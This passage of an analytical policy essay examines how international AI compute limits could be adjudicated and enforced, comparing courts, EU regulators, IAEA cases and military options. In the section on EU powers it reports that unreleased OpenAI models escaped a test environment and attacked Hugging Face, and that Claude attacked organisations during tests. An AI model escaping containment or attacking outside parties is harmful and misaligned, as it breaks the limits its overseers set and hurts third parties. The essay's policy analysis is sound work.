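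The larger difference is that the company can refuse. It also chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Three days before Amodei's September essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, which was lawful because Britain had requested the model but not required it.

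With a right of entry, the inspectorate would choose the site and the team, and a refusal would itself be a breach. It would also cover companies that never volunteered, which are the most likely to have something to hide. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* making embedded evaluators part of American legislation. Such a law could stop a company from withdrawing its consent, but would not by itself give inspectors from other countries a right of entry.

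## What could a court do that inspectors cannot?

Inspectors can recheck their work when a company disputes it, but they are poorly placed to judge the complaint because a retraction would embarrass them.

A judge would be needed for four kinds of dispute:

- **Does the project fall under the rule?** The company may dispute how inspectors counted its runs or its chips.
- **Was the inspection or order lawful?** The company may say that inspectors searched rooms outside their mandate, or that the agency ordered a pause without giving reasons.
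- **Did a state break the treaty?** The ISIA draft forbids governments to permit runs above the limit. If a company trained in secret, inspectors can measure the run, but someone has to decide whether the government knew or should have known.
- **Is a person criminally responsible?** An engineer who misread a meter and an executive who ordered false logs may have caused the same excess. A criminal court has to work out what each of them intended.

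A court would be a poor way to find projects. Judges wait for someone to bring a case, and people can't bring a case about a data centre they don't know exists. Judges can appoint experts, but usually only after a dispute has begun. In the first case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), about British warships that struck mines off Albania in 1946, the court sent naval experts to examine the area when the location of the explosions was already known.

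A court would depend on the inspectorate's evidence, so inspectors would have to collect it with a trial in mind. A company's lawyers would ask who had held a copied disk since the visit and whether anyone had changed it. Hashes recorded during the visit would help, because both sides could check the disk against them at the hearing.

### What the existing courts could hear

| Court | Who can start a case | Whom it can judge | What it can order |
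|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | States | States that have consented | An end to the breach, repair of the damage, interim measures |
| International Criminal Court | Its prosecutor, sometimes after a request from a member state or the Security Council | Individuals | Prison, fines, forfeiture |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | States, the International Seabed Authority, contractors | The same three | Compliance with the treaty or contract, damages, interim measures |
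| EU General Court | Companies, individuals, states | EU institutions, over their decisions | Annulment of a decision, suspension in the meantime |

The International Court of Justice is the natural place to decide whether a state broke an AI treaty, but it can rule only if that state has agreed to its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general consent in the mid-1980s, during Nicaragua's case against it, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause giving the court jurisdiction. The IAEA's statute has one, which sends unresolved disputes about the statute to the court. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a weaker clause that requires both sides to agree to each referral.

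A company cannot bring a case to the ICJ, so it has to persuade its government to bring one. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an electronics factory owned by the American company Raytheon. The United States took the case to the ICJ in 1987 and lost in 1989, 21 years after the requisition. A government might also decline to sue because it needs the other state's help with something else.

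The court can also give advisory opinions to UN bodies and some related agencies, including the IAEA. An AI agency with the same right could ask a general question, such as whether a state is responsible for chips that its companies rent abroad. The answer would be influential but not binding, and it might come late. The UN General Assembly asked for an opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025.

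### Pearce's case for learning from the criminal court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It cannot try companies, and the United States, China, Russia and India are not members. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce still thinks the drafters of an AI treaty should study the court closely. A cap on compute would mostly restrict companies and researchers, and Pearce regards the ICC as the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on anyone other than a state.

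Pearce worries about a company that does banned work in a country with lax rules and profits from it elsewhere. Each government can inspect what happens within its own borders, but it cannot reasonably review the company's operations everywhere else. Two features of the ICC might help with this.

An AI tribunal could adopt complementarity, the rule that the International Criminal Court can take a case only if no state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. If an American company lied about a training run, American prosecutors would have the first claim, and the tribunal would act only if they did nothing or ran a sham investigation. Governments would accept this more easily than a foreign court with automatic priority, and the tribunal would have far fewer cases.

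But complementarity is slow when the government is secretly behind the project. Its prosecutors could open an investigation and let it stall, and the tribunal might spend months proving that the investigation was not genuine. An AI treaty could deal with this by letting the tribunal order a halt itself if national authorities had not stopped a suspected training run within, say, five days. National authorities would still handle the prosecution.

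The other feature is the duty to cooperate under Part 9 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC. Members must arrest suspects, search premises, and preserve and hand over evidence when the court asks. Pearce points out that the data centre, the developers and the company responsible may all be in different countries. If an American developer rented chips in Malaysia, a tribunal with these powers could order Malaysia to preserve the logs before anyone erased them.

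Even members do not always comply with these duties. In September 2024 Mongolia, an ICC member, received Vladimir Putin on a state visit and did not arrest him, despite the court's warrant. The judges found Mongolia in breach but could only refer the matter to the other members.

Pearce acknowledges that the comparison with the International Criminal Court (ICC) has limits. Companies would be the main subjects of an AI treaty, many people would consider an oversized training run far less heinous than genocide, and states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. Pearce argues only that the ICC's rules and political history are worth learning from, and that an AI treaty should include some penalty, perhaps like the fines in the EU's AI Act.

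If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests, in a note to its ISIA draft, that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. This would be hard to do through the ICC. The new crime would apply only to members that accepted the amendment, and the court could not try citizens of members that refused. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, and most AI researchers would say they were trying to build something useful.

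Criminal trials are too slow to stop a training run. The ICC's first defendant, the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, arrived in The Hague in March 2006, and the judges convicted him six years later. The threat of prison might deter executives from falsifying records, but national courts could also impose prison sentences, mostly under existing fraud laws.

Drafters could give the court jurisdiction over companies. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals because the states that founded it chose that limit.

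### A court that companies can use

The Seabed Disputes Chamber is a closer model for companies. It is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, and can hear disputes between the International Seabed Authority and a company with a contract to explore the ocean floor. No company brought such a case until June 2026.

That month two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, brought cases against the Authority. They had held exploration contracts in the Pacific since 2011 and 2012. In 2025 their parent had sought American permission to mine in international waters. According to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, the Authority then told its technical committee to look for possible breaches of certain contracts. The subsidiaries complained that nobody had warned them or explained the grounds for suspicion.

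The chamber held a hearing within four weeks and issued unanimous interim orders on 18 July, 43 days after the first company filed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains that the judges found the companies plausibly had a right to know the allegations, answer them and have an impartial procedure. They also thought money might not make up for an unfair inquiry, so they ordered the Authority to tell the companies how it was conducting the inquiry.

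Hong (2026) notes in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the judges did not stop the inquiry. The orders also leave open who is right, and even whether the chamber has jurisdiction to decide.

This is a sensible compromise for an AI inspectorate to copy, because the company learns what it has to answer while the investigation continues. But a company with good lawyers could challenge every request for documents, or use a hearing to delay a visit until it had erased its disks. A treaty could prevent the second tactic by allowing challenges to a short-notice inspection only after the inspectors were inside.

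An AI tribunal would need broader powers of review than the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The law of the sea forbids the chamber to substitute its own discretion for that of the International Seabed Authority, so it mainly checks whether the Authority followed the rules. A company accused of an oversized training run would want judges who could also recount the computing operations used. The chamber is already strong on enforcement, because member states must enforce its decisions as they would those of their own highest courts.

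The chamber still has no authority over countries outside the law of the sea convention. The United States never joined, so the chamber cannot review the American permits that started the dispute. A company that disliked an AI tribunal could similarly look for a government outside the tribunal's treaty.

### How companies have challenged a designation in the EU

The EU courts have the most experience with companies that dispute their classification. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates an online platform as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The platform then has extra duties, such as assessing the risks it poses and publishing a record of its advertisements. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online store and the German fashion shop Zalando, and both companies sued.

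Zalando's case was about how to count its users. The company sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' business makes it an online platform in law. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated from the value of sales that only around 30 million of them should count as users of the platform, which would have put it below the threshold.

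The General Court rejected Zalando's appeal against its designation in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the main reason was that Zalando could not tell which of its visitors had seen other sellers' products, so the Commission could count all 83 million.

An AI tribunal could apply the same reasoning to a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. If the company kept no reliable record of which chips it used for training, the agency could count all the chips' operations as training. This would give companies a strong reason to keep good records.

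Zalando also argued that the law was too vague, because it did not specify how to count users and each company did it differently. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) reports the court's answer that a company must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate the total. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, adds that the court tolerated overestimates, since it only had to decide whether a platform had passed 45 million users. That approach works for a platform with 83 million users, but it would be much harsher on an AI company at 9 × 10²³ FLOP with a limit of 10²⁴, because a 15% overestimate would make a legal run count as illegal.

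Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that an online shop poses no systemic risk to society and that the extra duties violated its freedom to do business and its rights to property, equal treatment, free expression and privacy. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *DSA* (2025), the judges agreed that the duties interfered with several of these rights but found the interference justified. They found that legislators had broad discretion and had made no manifest error in deciding that marketplaces with more than 45 million users could be risky.

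If judges on an AI court took the same approach, they would ask only whether a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was obviously unreasonable, not whether it was the best one. That seems right, because judges know no more than anyone else about which training runs are dangerous. But a company with a good argument against the limit itself would have to take it to whoever sets the limit.

Zalando waited 26 months for its judgment and Amazon 28, and both appealed. The Commission has also designated companies as "gatekeepers" under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and two of those challenges show how much the timing can vary:

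| Company | Designation | First judgment | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months | Company lost |
| Amazon | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months | Company lost |
| ByteDance, for TikTok | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months | Company lost |
| Meta, for Messenger and Marketplace | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 months | Company won on Marketplace only |

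ByteDance's case was faster because the company asked for an expedited procedure and dropped some of its arguments to get it. ByteDance had passed the law's numerical thresholds, so the court presumed that it was a gatekeeper unless its evidence manifestly called this into question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the Commission had made some errors, but none affected the result. The appeal has taken much longer. In October 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended dismissing it, but the court had yet to give its final ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

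Meta won on this point because the Commission had used outdated facts. Five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could post on Marketplace, which removed the Commission's way of identifying business users. The Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), says that the Commission had wrongly relied on data from the previous three years alone. The Commission had also explained its decision too poorly for Meta to understand it or for judges to review it.

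The victory made little difference by then. The Commission had already dropped the Marketplace label in 2025, when the service fell below the user threshold (Republic World, *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger*, 2026). After a 33-month wait, the model an AI company had wanted to train would probably be out of date.

Meta and TikTok have also won cases over the fees that very large platforms pay for their supervision. The General Court annulled the two companies' fees because the Commission should have put its method of counting users into general legislation. However, it kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. An AI tribunal should also be able to keep an annulled decision in force temporarily. Otherwise one successful challenge to the method of counting FLOP could release from restraint every project the agency had measured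 that way.

### What Amazon had to do while it waited

In July 2023 Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its obligation to publish details of its advertising until the court had decided whether the obligation applied. The court's president granted part of the request that September, allowing Amazon to keep the advertising record private in the meantime.

The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this six months later, in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). Under EU law, a company has to show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the company's interests against those on the other side. Amazon passed the first two tests, because nobody can make published secrets confidential again or calculate the cost of losing them.

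It failed the third. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and nothing suggested that publication would threaten the company's survival. A suspension could have delayed the law's benefits for years. It would also have given Amazon an advantage over other large platforms, which had to publish their records in the meantime.

### The ISIA draft's council

The ISIA draft does not provide for judges. A state that suspects another of a breach notifies that state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask the Executive Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying" the matter. The council can ask the agency's staff for more documents and hold closed technical sessions. It then decides by majority vote whether there was a violation and what should follow, which may include the surrender of hardware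 and a call for sanctions.

A council could finish within a couple of weeks, much faster than any of the EU cases. It can also bargain better than judges can, for example by accepting extra monitoring from a government that would never admit to a breach.

The council's members are governments, and some would be allies or rivals of the accused. The draft does not require an accused member to give up its vote. The council would also be judging the results of an inspection it had approved. The company would have no right to be heard except through its government, and the council would not have to give reasons for its decisions.

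These defects matter more because the draft's definitions require states to assume that a training run is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits without the agency's authorisation. As a last resort, the draft allows military action against projects with that aim. A mistake in counting operations could therefore lead to military action, which is the strongest reason to have someone independent check the count first.

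Few researchers have proposed an alternative in any detail. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose a system of adjudication to decide whether an AI system's behaviour respects rights such as the right to life. Developers would train their systems to predict its rulings, so the adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases. Their proposal concerns how finished systems behave, so it does not help to measure a training run, but published rulings would be just as useful for compute limits. Once a tribunal had decided whether one company's changes to another's model counted towards the original run, every other company could plan around the ruling.

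The best arrangement is probably for the council to set the limits and choose the response to a breach, while a small permanent tribunal decides what happened and whether it broke the rules. No single state should be able to block the appointment of judges. The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had refused for years to approve new members.

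### A worked appeal

The company from the earlier inspection example had 1,000 H100s and declared a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could not explain another 300,000 chip-hours, enough for 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the agency concludes that the company spent these hours on the same run, which would bring the run's total to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and designates the project as over the limit of 10²⁴. The company denies this and wants to continue training. Suppose also that the treaty has a tribunal that must rule within 30 days.

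**Training stops on the first day.** Even by its own figures, the company is only 2 × 10²³ FLOP below the limit, which its chips could use up in six days. Training until the ruling would add about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as an entire run at the limit. The company can save a checkpoint, use the chips to serve customers, and resume later if it wins. If it kept training and lost, the agency would have to make sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model. Under the test that Amazon failed, the balance clearly favours a pause. Under a milder rule, such as the EU's safety duties for large models, the company could keep training until the ruling while carrying out those duties.

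**A single judge reviews the pause by day 3.** Without this review, an automatic pause would let a careless agency, or a rival that fed it false tips, hold up a project for a month. The agency should have to show reasonable grounds for its finding, a low standard but one that requires more than suspicion. It should also pay compensation if it loses. At $2 an hour per chip, 1,000 idle H100s would cost at most $1.4 million over 30 days. For 100,000 chips, the cost would be up to $144 million, so the member states would need to set up a fund in advance.

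**The company sees the evidence by day 7.** Most of it would be the company's own logs and the inspectors' calculations. But suppose the agency also has an intercepted message in which an employee mentions extra training at night, and the government that supplied the message won't let the company read it.

Courts have dealt with secret evidence before. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. It held that judges must ignore evidence that the authorities will not show them. If there is a good reason to keep evidence from the accused, the judges can provide a summary and take into account that the accused could not challenge the original. Some countries also use lawyers with security clearance, who can see the evidence but cannot discuss it with their client.

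Secret evidence is harder to use in a criminal trial. In 2008 the ICC's judges halted Lubanga's trial before it had properly begun, because prosecutors held more than 200 confidential documents that they could not show the defence. The trial started about seven months later. This is another reason for inspectors to treat a secret tip only as a lead. In this case the tribunal gives the company a summary of the message and attaches little weight to it.

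**Experts recount the hours by day 24.** The run is over the limit only if at least 140,000 of the 300,000 unexplained hours went into it. Following the Zalando ruling, the tribunal presumes that all of them did unless the company shows otherwise. Repair records prove that broken chips account for 90,000 hours. Independent experts then re-run a larger sample of the customer work and find that it took 100,000 more hours than the inspectors had estimated. That leaves 110,000 unexplained hours, enough for 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

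On day 30, the tribunal annuls the designation and ends the pause, because the run would total about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, even if all the unexplained hours went into training. The judges also tell the company that it can add only 4 × 10²² FLOP to the run, about a day's work for its chips, unless it can explain those hours.

If the repair records had been missing, 200,000 hours would have been unexplained, the presumption would have put the run at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company would have lost. That may be acceptable when the consequence is a halt to one training run. The tribunal should want positive evidence that the hours went into training before it orders a company to surrender its chips. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that an executive knew about the training before it could imprison them.

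The presumption would also have to allow for measurement error. Accounting by power use could miss a whole banned run at a large site, so if judges presumed the worst about every operation that inspectors could not rule out, they would find nearly every large data centre guilty. The presumption is fair only for hours that the company could reasonably have recorded but did not.

Thirty days is an ambitious deadline for a ruling. The Seabed Disputes Chamber took longer than that just to issue interim orders, and ByteDance's expedited case took eight months. A tribunal with permanent judges and its own technical staff might meet the deadline if the dispute was about counting. A dispute over what the treaty meant by "a single run" could take months, and the judges would then have to review the pause regularly.

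A court can issue an urgent order much faster than a final judgment. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom American authorities had not told of his right to contact a German consulate. The court issued its order within about a day. Arizona executed LaGrand a few hours later, and two years passed before the court confirmed that such orders are legally binding.

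## What could be done about a project that ignores the limits?

A tribunal can rule that a training run is illegal, but the people running it may carry on regardless. Somebody then has to stop them or make it too expensive to continue. The possible responses range from mild to severe, and most work far better against a company than against a state:

| Response | Who would carry it out | Against a company | Against a small state | Against a great power |
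|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | The monitoring body | Worries customers and investors | Embarrassing, rarely enough | Weak, but gives others grounds to act |
| Order to pause | The body, through the host government | Works if national law backs it | Works if the government fears what comes next | Works only if it agrees |
| Extra monitoring | Inspectors | Works with the host's help | Often possible as part of a deal | Works only if it agrees |
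| Fines | National regulators, the European Commission | Works if the company has sales or assets | Hard to collect | Practically impossible |
| Loss of market access | Importing governments | Strong if it sells abroad | Strong | Limited by its large home market |
| Loss of chip supply | Chip-making states | Strong against future projects | Strong against future projects | Slows a chip importer, not a chip maker |
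| Surrender of hardware | Police, with inspectors watching | Works with the host's help | Usually needs something in return | Very unlikely |
| Sanctions | The Security Council or groups of states | Asset freezes and export bans can cripple it | Painful but slow | It can veto UN sanctions and retaliate against others |
| Force | Individual states | Unnecessary if the host cooperates | Can destroy buildings, but not every copy of a model | Risks a major war |

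The company column applies only if the company's own government wants it to stop. If the government protects the company, stopping the company is about as hard as stopping the government.

### Pauses, chip bans and surrender

A public finding of a violation rarely stops anyone by itself, but governments need one to justify harsher steps to their courts and allies. Under the ISIA draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a pause can follow quickly because the agency can pause a declared run without a council vote. A run that a state has halted for exceeding the limit can resume only with the agency's approval. Both rules work only if the host government complies.

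Losing access to supplies can badly hurt a company, as it did ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea, then misled US officials about disciplining the staff responsible. In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from selling parts to ZTE, and within a month the company had stopped its main operations. The ban ended in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen monitors. But President Trump had eased the penalty after China's president appealed to him during a trade dispute. An AI company with a powerful government behind it might get similar help.

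The ISIA draft would restrict the supply of AI chips to whole countries. The agency would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. This would give states a strong reason to join, but it wouldn't affect chips that a violator already has. An owner with 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run without buying more. A chip ban would therefore mainly hinder later, larger projects.

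States have occasionally surrendered hardware or material, usually as part of a bargain. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in preparation for the nuclear deal, which lifted sanctions. Libya gave up its nuclear equipment in 2003 and 2004 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, and North Korea has cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. A state asked to hand over its AI chips would probably want promises about its security as well as its trade.

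### What the EU can do to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is the nearest thing to an international body that can already punish an AI developer. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to use four powers over providers of general-purpose models, usually in this order:

1. **Request information.** A provider may have to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and safety reports.
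2. **Evaluate the model.** If those are not enough, the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains.
3. **Request changes.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also make a company's own promises binding.
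4. **Impose a fine.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The law's 3% maximum also applies to companies that withhold information, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for them.

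A fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. For a start-up with no sales, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly the price of 500 H100s. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If a company had $40 billion in turnover and regulators caught one violation in four, the average cost of a violation would be at most $300 million. A company that expected a banned model to earn more than that would still expect to profit from breaking the ban. Fines are therefore better at making companies keep records than at enforcing a ban.

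The first serious test of these powers began before they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before announcing the attacks publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

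In its first formal requests for information, in August, the Commission also asked developers of leading models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and added that the companies did not always know what their AI agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

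On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It has not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

### The research exemption

Both companies may have a legal defence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the clause that exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The clause does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the law does not specify what happens when a model escapes a closed test into the real world.

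A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model inside a company might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped negotiate the act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

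The Commission's reading seems reasonable for an escape, because the damage happens outside the laboratory. It would not help much with an oversized training run that stays inside the laboratory. The duty to notify the Commission covers some unreleased projects, but the law's main duties concern models for the market. A treaty that limits training could not copy the law's research exemption, because almost any developer could call a training run research. The EU law also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

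EU law allows the Commission to request that a model be restricted or recalled, but the penalty for ignoring the request is a fine. So Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, was largely right when he told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were its strongest power, at least against a company determined to disobey.

The office is also small. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in compliance and 38 in safety. Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that cases could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. That same month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital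 Services Act, from entering the country.

In 2026, after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Any body that tried to punish an American AI company could expect similar pressure, and a small country acting alone would find it much harder to resist.

### The IAEA's hardest cases

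Inspectors have more experience with governments that break the rules. The IAEA's cases against North Korea, Syria and Iran show where enforcement tends to fail:

| Case | Detection | Formal finding | Referral to the Security Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992, mainly by the IAEA | April 1993 | April 1993 | A freeze from 1994 to 2002, then a nuclear test and UN sanctions in 2006 |
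| Syria | 2007, by foreign intelligence | June 2011 | June 2011 | No Security Council action; Israel had already bombed the site |
| Iran, first case | 2002, by an exiled opposition group | September 2005 | February 2006 | UN sanctions from December 2006, then the nuclear deal |
| Iran, second case | From 2019, by the IAEA | June 2025 | September 2026 | War, and inspectors shut out of the bombed sites |

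In North Korea, inspection worked almost exactly as its designers had hoped. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, which meant it might have had much more than it declared. The government refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and by April the IAEA had reported it to the Security Council.

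The Council only called on North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme the following year, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. North Korea built the bomb even though the IAEA had caught its violation more than 13 years before the test.

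Israel bombed a secret building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the following April the United States published intelligence indicating that it had been a nuclear reactor. By the time Syria admitted inspectors in June 2008, the government had cleared the site. The inspectors found uranium particles, but Syria refused further visits. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor, and Russia and China opposed any action by the UN Security Council. Inspectors got wider access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

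Iran's first case produced the best result, the nuclear deal of 2015, although Iran gradually cut back its cooperation after the United States left the deal. The second case began when inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* reports that Iran has failed to give credible answers about the traces since 2019. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft joined the attack later that month.

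### Brundage's lesson, and events since

Writing during the 2025 bombing of Iran, Brundage concluded that an IAEA for AI may be necessary but would not be enough, because trusted facts do not settle how governments should respond to a state that breaks the rules. The IAEA had good access and credibility in Iran, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, yet there was still a war. Brundage thought the crisis might have been avoided if the 2015 nuclear deal had survived. The deal was meant to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, which would have left time to negotiate. The most dangerous steps in AI might take months, but he warned that some could take only hours or even seconds.

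Events since then support the conclusion and show a further drawback of military attacks. The 2025 attacks damaged Iran's nuclear plants but also destroyed much of the shared knowledge about its programme. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* reports that a year later the agency could no longer say how much there was or where it was.

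Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 under the nuclear deal's "snapback" clause. The sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return, though both called the move invalid. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to chip exports. Shipments to a state that refused an inspection would stop after a fixed number of days unless the council voted to continue them.

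A new war began in February 2026. That September, 23 of the 35 states on the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council again, but Western diplomats thought Council action unlikely because Russia and China had voted against the referral (Kleine Zeitung's *IAEA bringt Iran im Atomstreit vor UNO-Sicherheitsrat*). In October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, rejected unlimited inspections and argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blamed the victim, as reported by Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran had restricted inspectors well before the attacks, so the attacks only partly explain the restrictions,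 but they gave Iran a much better excuse for them.

### Sabotage and military action

The most contested part of the ISIA draft would allow a member to attack an AI project. A state with "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, could sabotage the work through cyber operations, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. The target could be a member, a non-member or a private group. The attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council would have to come first.

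The draft justifies this as self-defence. It assumes that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and its notes compare the danger to a mass nuclear exchange. A state that waited for the harm to begin might have no chance to defend itself. If that assumption is true, the argument is strong, because the limits would protect nobody if one determined government could ignore them.

International law is a serious obstacle to military strikes on a project. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept strikes against a danger that may appear later. A training run is not an armed attack, and its developers may sincerely expect it to help people. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, every member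 of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack. Members of an AI treaty could promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but they could not waive a non-member's rights, and the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

Force might also fail or lead to war. After the 1981 strike, Iraq built a much larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A cyberattack, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. A bombed data centre would be expensive to rebuild, but the operator could have copied the model to another country beforehand. Under the draft, members would agree not to retaliate against a justified strike. A nuclear-armed government might not keep that promise after missiles had hit its territory,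 and a non-member would not have made it.

Mistakes are the other danger. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 large sites are hiding a banned run, and that analysts' methods catch 99% of these but wrongly flag 2% of the innocent sites. About 20 of the 25 sites they flagged would be innocent. An inspection could clear most of them, but a missile strike would leave no chance to check. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, largely because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. It never proved that the factory had made chemical weapons.

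The ISIA draft presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit is aimed at superintelligence. This makes the risk worse, because the presumption would cover a run no larger than DeepSeek-R1's. Bombing a site over such a run would be grossly disproportionate, and the draft's proportionality requirement should rule it out, but a state eager to attack could cite the presumption instead. It would be safer to drop the presumption for military action and require separate evidence of what the project could achieve.

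### When the run finishes first

Under the ISIA draft, a state could open a suspected site about two days after an accusation, if the council voted within a day and the host then used its full 24 hours. If the accuser first asked for an explanation, the host would have another five days, so the process would take about a week. At 40% utilisation, some banned runs would finish sooner:

| Size of run | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
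|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
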